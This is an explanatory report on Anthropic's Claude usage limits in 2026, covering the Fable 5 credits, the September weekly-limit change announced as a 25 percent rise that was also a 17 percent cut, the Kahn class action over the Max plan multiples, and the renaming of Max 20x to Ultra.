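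The resets also made it harder for subscribers to judge the size of the weekly limit from their own use. Someone who got an unusual amount of work done in a week with a reset could easily have attributed it to the 50 percent increase.

### Paying separately for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Days later the US government restricted its export on national security grounds, and it returned to users worldwide around the start of July. Under a promotion, subscribers could then spend up to half of their weekly limit on it at no extra cost. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported on 7 July that the promotion would end at midnight Pacific time and that subscribers would then have to pay for the model by use.

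Anthropic postponed the change and then made it for only some plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the promotion ran until the end of 19 July. Fable 5 then became a standard part of Max plans and of premium seats on Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, with use still capped at half of the weekly limit. Pro subscribers and people with standard seats have since had to buy usage credits for it. The blogger paddo wrote that Anthropic metered Fable 5 and reversed itself within two weeks, which is true for Max but not for Pro.

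Fable use counts toward the weekly limit and can take up at most half of it. This cap is unrelated to the 50 percent increase for Claude Code, which was in force at the same time. Fable uses up the allowance faster than Anthropic's other models, so a Max subscriber who splits the week's allowance evenly between Fable and other models gets fewer tokens from the Fable half.

To soften the change, Anthropic gave Pro subscribers who claimed it a one-time $100 in usage credits, five times the plan's monthly fee. Team plans got $100 per standard seat, up to $2,500 in total, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026). Subscribers could spend the credits on any model, even after reaching a limit. The credits expired on 17 September, three days after the weekly limit in Claude Code fell.

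Anthropic attributed the staggered changes to unexpectedly high demand and denied that it was trying to restrict access, according to Android Authority. For a Pro subscriber, managing demand this way differs little from restricting access. Charging for each use is one way to hold down demand when chips are short, and here it shifted the cost of the scarcest model to subscribers on the cheaper plans.

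### Up 25 percent, down 17 percent

On 29 August Anthropic announced on its X account for developers that it was "permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%" from 14 September. The temporary 50 percent increase would stay until then. In a second post in the thread, Anthropic said this was a 17 percent reduction from the current level. Reece (2026), a programmer, quoted both posts on a blog and commented, "I had to read it a few times. It's actually bad news."

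Both percentages are correct. If the standard weekly limit is 100, the temporary increase raised it to 150, and the new permanent limit is 125. That is 25 percent above the standard limit and 16.7 percent below the temporary one, a figure Anthropic rounded up to 17. The change took effect on schedule, as Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %* reported two days later.

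Anthropic said it chose the new level after evaluating how much Claude Code capacity it could sustainably provide (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*). This fits Anthropic's warning of 18 August.

A weekly allowance of 125 units covers 6.25 full sessions of 20 units. That is more than the five of early May but fewer than the ten of April, when sessions were half as large. The effect on the five imaginary subscribers from the earlier example varies a great deal. The figures are units of work per week:

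| Subscriber | Wanted | Before 6 May | From 6 May | From 13 May | From 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stopped partway through each workday | 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One very heavy session each workday | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One very heavy session every day | 140 | 70 | 100 | 140 | 125 |
| Two very heavy sessions each workday | 200 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 125 |

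The first three subscribers never needed the temporary increase, so they lost nothing when it ended. The fourth could finish everything over the summer but now falls 15 units short, a loss of 11 percent. Only the last subscriber loses the full 17 percent. If the week starts on Monday, that person used to run out in the middle of Thursday's second session and now runs out early in Thursday's first session.

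All five can still do at least as much per week as after the changes of 6 May, and four can do more than before those changes. The mix of real subscribers may be quite different. Anthropic's only estimate, from July 2025, is that fewer than 5 percent of people reach the weekly limit. Vonk noted that the company had never updated it.

For subscribers who used their full weekly limit, the September change worked like a price increase. The same fee bought 125 units instead of 150, so each unit cost 20 percent more than in the summer, though still 20 percent less than before May. Le Monde Informatique pointed out that teams which had planned around the higher limit would have to use less, accept more interruptions or buy more capacity. A team of five who each used all 150 units would need a sixth member with their own seat to do the same work.

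In paddo's view, flat-price plans generally change their prices this way, by adjusting the limit while keeping the fee the same. paddo's example is a Hacker News commenter who paid $800 a month for a set of Max 20x accounts and estimated that the tokens would cost about $12,000 at API prices. That is one user's estimate, and few subscribers get anything like 15 times their fee in usage. But it shows why a company that needs to control costs would adjust the weekly limit first.

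### The charge of doublespeak

The first post of 29 August had drawn 5.4 million views by early September. X users attached a warning that limits were about to fall, using Community Notes, a feature that lets users write and rate short pieces of context for other people's posts. Hacker News commenters called the announcement "doublespeak" and "a straightforward lie". Notebookcheck wrote that Anthropic had "tucked this admission away in a threaded reply".

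The best defense of Anthropic came from paddo, who was otherwise critical but argued that Anthropic had not lied because neither post contained a false statement. Some reports had claimed that Anthropic deleted the thread after users caught it out, then reposted it with the reduction included. But paddo found the original still online with the Community Note attached. Both posts had the same timestamp, so Anthropic had published the 17 percent figure itself in the same minute as the 25 percent one.

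This answers the accusation of lying. The complaint about doublespeak is stronger, because people often see a post on X without the rest of its thread. Anthropic mentioned the current 50 percent increase in the first post, so someone who read only that post could have worked out that limits would fall, but only by noticing the word "standard" and doing the subtraction. The choice of starting point also affected the coverage. The Mac Observer put only the 25 percent rise in the headline of Saini's article, which explains the reduction further down, while Le Monde Informatique put only the 17 percent cut in its headline.

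Paddo drafted a plainer announcement, stating that the temporary increase ends on 13 September, that Anthropic is keeping half of it, that the new limit is 17 percent lower than today's, and how much usage each plan allows per week. Anthropic included the first three points in some form but left out the last. It has not given subscribers weekly figures in hours since the 2025 estimates.

Anthropic promised "exciting changes that will make it feel like you're getting more from Claude", along with better visibility and control of usage. Better information would help subscribers who unknowingly waste their allowance on long conversations. But "feel like" was a poor choice of words in a thread about a reduction, and paddo objected that users wanted a number rather than a promise about how the changes would feel.

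### Whether a four-month promotion is still a promotion

In paddo's view, Anthropic's real mistake was the promotion itself, and the wording in August mattered less. Users learn what a product gives them by using it, and after about sixteen weeks they thought of 150 as their limit, so Anthropic could no longer end the promotion without appearing to take something away. The argument is strongest for people who subscribed after 13 May, because they had never had the standard weekly limit and saw no rise in September.

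Even people who read the terms got used to the higher limits. Vonk knew the increase was temporary but still built a weekly routine around it, starting agent jobs of up to two hours on the morning after each reset.

Vonk nevertheless made a good case for promotions, arguing that while the supply of chips is uncertain, a promotion is "the only honest instrument a provider has". A company has to honor a permanent increase even on its worst day, with its busiest customers using the model that needs the most computing power, but it can choose the date a promotion ends.

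That argument suits May 2026 well. Anthropic was waiting for a large amount of rented capacity and had just misjudged its own growth. It also helps to explain why the company made one increase permanent and the other temporary. Doubling the five-hour limit had not raised the most that anyone could use in a week. Raising the weekly limit did so for every eligible subscriber, including those who run agents overnight, so it was the riskier promise. (Vonk's own explanation is that the permanent increase came only once the power was available. In fact Anthropic announced it before all of the SpaceX capacity had arrived.)

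A promotion also passes the uncertainty on to users, as Vonk acknowledged. Anthropic can see how much capacity it has, while subscribers may learn of a shortage when an agent stops halfway through a job. Vonk's answer was to keep essential weekly work within the standard limit and use the extra allowance for experiments and large refactors that could wait. Anyone who did the same would have lost nothing essential on 14 September. The advice is sensible, but it means treating a third of the available allowance as if it might end within days, so that third is worth less than the rest.

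Anthropic has not said why it kept extending the increase. According to paddo, it could not end the promotion in July because it had just angered subscribers over Fable 5, and after that, extending it again was easier each time than arguing about ending it. The dates are consistent with this account, since Anthropic granted the longest extension on 18 July, a day before Pro subscribers lost Fable 5 from their allowance. But having spare capacity for another month could also explain the extension.

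Competition may have played a part too. Many professionals pay for several AI subscriptions, and paddo expected the September cut to make them use OpenAI's Codex more without canceling Claude. That shift would be hard for Anthropic to see in its subscriber numbers. But Codex was probably less attractive than it had been a month earlier because, according to Notebookcheck, OpenAI had restored a five-hour limit on it only days before Anthropic's announcement.

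The case for keeping the increase temporary weakened over the summer. Two months of an uncertain offer is reasonable when new chips are arriving, but by the third extension Anthropic had three months of data on what the higher limit cost. It could then have made 25 percent permanent and extended only the other 25 percent. Subscribers would have ended up with the same allowance in September and would have known eleven days earlier how much of it was permanent.

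## The Max plan dispute and the end of the top plan's five-hour limit, June to December 2026

### Five and 20 times what

Anthropic raised and lowered its limits several times in 2026, but until the end of October it continued to sell Max 5x as five times Pro's usage and Max 20x as 20 times. The April 2025 launch post, which survives in Japanese as Anthropic's *Max planの紹介* (2025), gave these multiples without tying either to a session, a week or a month.

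At first, the five-hour limit was the only one, so a subscriber with 20 times Pro's allowance in every session could also use 20 times as much in a week. When Anthropic added weekly limits in August 2025, it gave Max 20x a much smaller multiple of Pro's weekly allowance. The "20x" was then accurate only for a session, but Anthropic kept the name for another 14 months.

Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued over this in federal court in San Francisco on 14 June 2026. He had upgraded from Pro to Max 5x in January and to Max 20x on 21 April, according to *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026). He wants to represent everyone in the United States who has bought either Max plan on Claude's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025. Anthropic declined to comment at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*.

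Kahn alleges that the sign-up page misled buyers. It displayed "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro" next to a monthly price, which he argues would lead a reasonable buyer to expect the multiple to hold over a month, or at least a week. A note at the bottom said that usage limits applied. Anthropic explained those limits on help pages, which buyers did not have to open to subscribe.

### Kahn's arithmetic

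Kahn's figures come from the weekly hours Anthropic estimated for each plan in its July 2025 emails. For Sonnet 4, the estimates give Max 5x 3.5 times as many hours as Pro, and Max 20x 6 times as many. Anthropic sent each subscriber only the email for their own plan, so Kahn argues that no individual could have checked the multiples.

His estimate for Opus 4 is weaker. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no Opus hours, so Kahn assumed they got a fifth of the Max 5x hours and concluded that Max 20x delivered six to eight times Pro. That assumption relies on the 5x label he disputes. It also favors Anthropic, because if Max 5x had 3.5 times Pro's Opus hours, its ratio for Sonnet, the same calculation would give Max 20x only 4 to 5.6 times Pro.

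The sign-up page also advertised Max 20x with the words "Save 50%". This is correct if the names 20x and 5x describe the usage each plan provides, since four times the usage for twice the price halves the cost of each unit. By the 2025 hours, however, Max 20x provided only 1.7 times as much Sonnet as Max 5x, so each hour cost about 17 percent more.

Kahn also alleges that one full five-hour session could take 15 percent of his weekly allowance on Max 20x. At that rate, fewer than seven full sessions would use up the week's allowance. He says only that he observed this within weeks of his upgrade in April, a period in which Anthropic doubled the session limit and then raised the weekly limit in Claude Code. A full session would take 24 percent of the weekly allowance in force since September if he measured his figure before 6 May, 12 percent if he measured it in the following week, and 18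 percent if he measured it from 13 May. All three estimates rest on one person's unverified figure, but they are roughly similar to the 16 percent in the invented example of a 20-unit session and a 125-unit week.

Other subscribers had noticed the mismatch too. Kahn quotes one who compared usage data from before and after upgrading from Max 5x to Max 20x, and found that the weekly limit had grown by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 instead of four. Another had used half of the weekly allowance in less than 36 hours, and complained that the bigger plan only made the sessions longer. In May, Reddit users had raised the same objection to the doubled five-hour limit.

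### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would have barred Kahn from refiling it. It argued that the plan terms clearly referred to additional use per session and that his reading required "impermissible leaps", as Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports a related argument that the subscribers were ignoring what the company had actually promised. Anthropic also pointed out that its website disclosed the weekly limits and its rules for changing them, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026).

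Anthropic had a basis for the per-session reading before the lawsuit. When it named the plans, it limited only usage per session, and its help page *What is the Pro plan?* describes that plan's advantage as "More usage per session than the Free plan". But this explains the label's origin better than it explains why a customer in 2026 should have understood it that way, since someone who had never used Claude had no reason to think in five-hour sessions.

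By the autumn a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, was suing alongside Kahn, and the court was considering their claims in one consolidated complaint. On 9 September, Tate (2026) had described a new class action, probably part of this case, in *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*.

### The ruling of 6 November

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed the case to continue on 6 November. His *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, published on Justia, applies a test from California consumer law: whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Tse noted that courts rarely dismiss a case on this ground so early, because whether an advertisement deceives people is usually a question of fact. He also had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at this stage, so the 3.5 and 6 in his order are their numbers, which he has not verified.

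On those terms, Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading" because subscribers pay by the month and could reasonably expect five or 20 times Pro's usage per month. He added that, under the two limits, a Max 20x subscriber can reach the weekly limit sooner than a Max 5x subscriber because the 20x plan's sessions are larger.

Anthropic's strongest evidence was its own disclosure that the multiples applied per session. Tse gave it little weight because, he wrote, it was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

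Three claims can go ahead: negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract, and Smith's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a California law against deceptive sales practices. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under the same law because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude Max for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many people who pay $100 or $200 a month for a coding tool use it to earn a living, and they may also have trouble relying on a law that protects only people who buy for personal use.

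Tse also dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, Constantin reports. In the same order, however, he found the advertising plausibly misleading.

He also rejected the claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. That claim was the most relevant to changes like the peak-hour reduction of March, which Anthropic imposed on people partway through a month they had already paid for. The case is now about how Anthropic described the plans and whether it delivered what it promised, and much less about its freedom to adjust limits.

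Tse gave the plaintiffs until 2 December to amend the dismissed claims. If they don't, Anthropic must answer the existing complaint by 16 December, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). The ruling did not find Anthropic liable or decide whether the two men may represent other subscribers.

### Max 20x becomes Ultra

On 30 October, a week before the ruling, Anthropic dropped the numbers from the plan names. Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra, with the same prices of $100 and $200 a month and the same weekly limits. Existing subscribers were moved over automatically. Anthropic also removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. At first, this change covered most existing subscribers on that plan.

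New accounts keep a temporary limit until Anthropic has verified them. Anthropic does this automatically, using the account and its payment history, to prevent fraud and abuse. 林 (2026) explains in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* that confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and does not lift the limit. Anthropic gives no fixed waiting time. Subscribers get an email when the limit ends, and the bar for the current session disappears from their usage page.

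The precaution makes sense because a five-hour limit restricts how much someone with a stolen card can use before the payment fails. Without it, that person could use up a whole week's allowance at once.

Mike Overell, who leads Anthropic's subscription products, explained the new names in a post on X. He wrote that the 20 in Max 20x originally described the five-hour limit, and that Anthropic later added a weekly limit of only ten times Pro's. He acknowledged that the name could mislead people and apologized for the poor communication, according to 梦瑶 (2026), in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封*. This history matches Anthropic's defense in court, but his admission that the label was confusing is closer to the plaintiffs' position. That admission doesn't settle the dispute, because a confusing label isn't necessarily unlawful.

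### Ten times Pro or six

Overell's figure is higher than Kahn's but only half what the name suggested. Anthropic's current page for the $100 plan, *What is the Max plan?*, lists five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week", so Max now has the same multiple for both periods.

| Plan | Multiple in the old name | Weekly multiple alleged by Kahn (Sonnet 4, 2025) | Weekly multiple given by Anthropic (autumn 2026) |
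|---|---|---|---|
| Max 5x, now Max | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Max 20x, now Ultra | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Max 20x compared with Max 5x | 4 | 1.7 | 2 |

The increases of May and September don't explain the difference, because they raised the weekly limit by the same percentage on every plan. Anthropic may have changed the multiples at some other time since August 2025. Or both sets of figures may be right but measure different things. Anthropic's emails estimated how many hours most subscribers would get, and people on the larger plans probably had bigger projects and ran more copies of Claude Code at once. They would use more tokens per hour, so ten times the allowance could last them only six times as long. This second explanation seems quite likely, but Anthropic has published nothing to confirm it.

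The answer matters most to Max 5x buyers. If their weekly allowance was always five times Pro's, they got what they were promised under any reading of the plan's name, and their part of the case is weak. Max 20x buyers got less than 20 times Pro's weekly allowance whichever figure is right.

Anthropic's own multiples also undercut the advertised 50 percent saving. Pro costs $20 for one unit of weekly allowance, Max $100 for five and Ultra $200 for ten, so all three plans cost $20 per unit. Subscribers saved money only if they counted individual sessions and never reached the weekly limit.

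They also show that the May doubling was worth less on the top plan, where subscribers had the least room to use bigger sessions before reaching the weekly limit. A Max 20x session was 20 times the size of a Pro session, but the weekly allowance was only ten times as large, so it covered half as many full sessions as Pro's did. If a full session took 15 percent of Kahn's weekly allowance, one on Pro or Max 5x would have taken about 7.5 percent.

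### Working without a five-hour limit

Removing the five-hour limit helps people who work in long bursts, but it does not increase the weekly allowance. Suppose someone codes only at weekends, for ten hours a day, and wants 60 units each day. With the five-hour limit, two sessions a day would provide 40 units, or 80 over the weekend. Without it, they can use all 120, which is just within the weekly limit of 125. The five imaginary subscribers from the earlier example would gain nothing, because none of them wanted more than one 20-unit session could provide.

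The change also lets people use up their weekly allowance much sooner. A subscriber whose full session took 15 percent of the week needed a seventh session to run out, and it could not begin until 30 hours after the first. A verified Ultra subscriber running several agents could now run out in a day and then wait almost a week. The Canadian company Maborak Technologies examined one subscriber's Claude Code records from October and found that heavy use did tend to be concentrated in short bursts. 林 cites the analysis but rightly warns against applying it to every Ultra account.

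The change carries little risk for Anthropic over a whole week, because the weekly limit still caps total use. The risk is at busy hours, when a verified subscriber can now use far more than one session's allowance. In March, Anthropic had lowered the five-hour limit during those same hours because chips were short. Dropping the limit suggests that Anthropic had more capacity at peak times by the end of October, or that it expected few Ultra subscribers to exceed the old limit at the same time.

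### OpenAI's offer the day before

The day before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had doubled the usage allowances for Codex and for ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, on its Pro 100, 200 and 500 plans and on Business Premium, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额* (2026). Anthropic's change only let some of its customers use the same amount faster. Tibo, who runs Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, replied to Anthropic's announcement, joking that Anthropic should have announced a 28-day reset period instead.

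智东西 saw the new Ultra terms as an attempt to win and keep users as competition intensified, which is probably part of the explanation. 梦瑶 also treated the change as a response to long-standing complaints about the 20x label. The lawsuit gave Anthropic another reason to stop using that label, though the company did not cite the suit.

One joke on X was that Fable uses up the five-hour limit so quickly that the only solution is to buy the $200 plan. This is half true for a Max subscriber, because the $200 plan, Ultra, removes the five-hour limit but keeps a separate weekly limit for Fable. Ultra costs twice as much as Max and allows twice as much Fable per week.

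### The limits in December 2026

By late November Anthropic had also added the limit reset. A subscriber who has one can use it to restore either the five-hour or the weekly allowance in full. Anthropic chose the dates of the summer resets, but subscribers choose when to use these, so they can wait until the weekly allowance has almost run out and gain nearly a full extra week's allowance. Anthropic also reserves the right to add further caps, including monthly ones, to manage capacity.

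The table shows what subscribers still have from each of the May changes. The only public evidence that the doubled five-hour limit remains is that Anthropic made it permanent and has announced no reduction since. The last column compares the weekly limit in Claude Code with the standard limit that applied before the temporary increase of 13 May.

| Plan | Five-hour limit | Peak-hour reduction in Claude Code | Weekly limit in Claude Code |
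|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Not part of the May doubling | No end announced | Not part of the increases |
| Pro | Doubled | Ended | 25% above standard |
| Max | Doubled, five times Pro | Ended | 25% above standard, five times Pro |
| Ultra | None for verified accounts, temporary limit for others | Ended | 25% above standard, ten times Pro |
| Team and seat-based Enterprise | Doubled | Never applied | 25% above standard |

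API customers have kept the full May increase for Opus, and their output limits have since risen further. The table shows limits in tokens per minute and pairs each current tier with the May tier that had the same input limit, so Tier 1 has no direct successor. The latest figures are from November.

| Tier now (tier in May) | Input before 6 May | Input from 6 May | Input now | Output before 6 May | Output from 6 May | Output now |
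|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (2) | 450,000 | 2 million | 2 million | 90,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Build (3) | 800,000 | 5 million | 5 million | 160,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Scale (4) | 2 million | 10 million | 10 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
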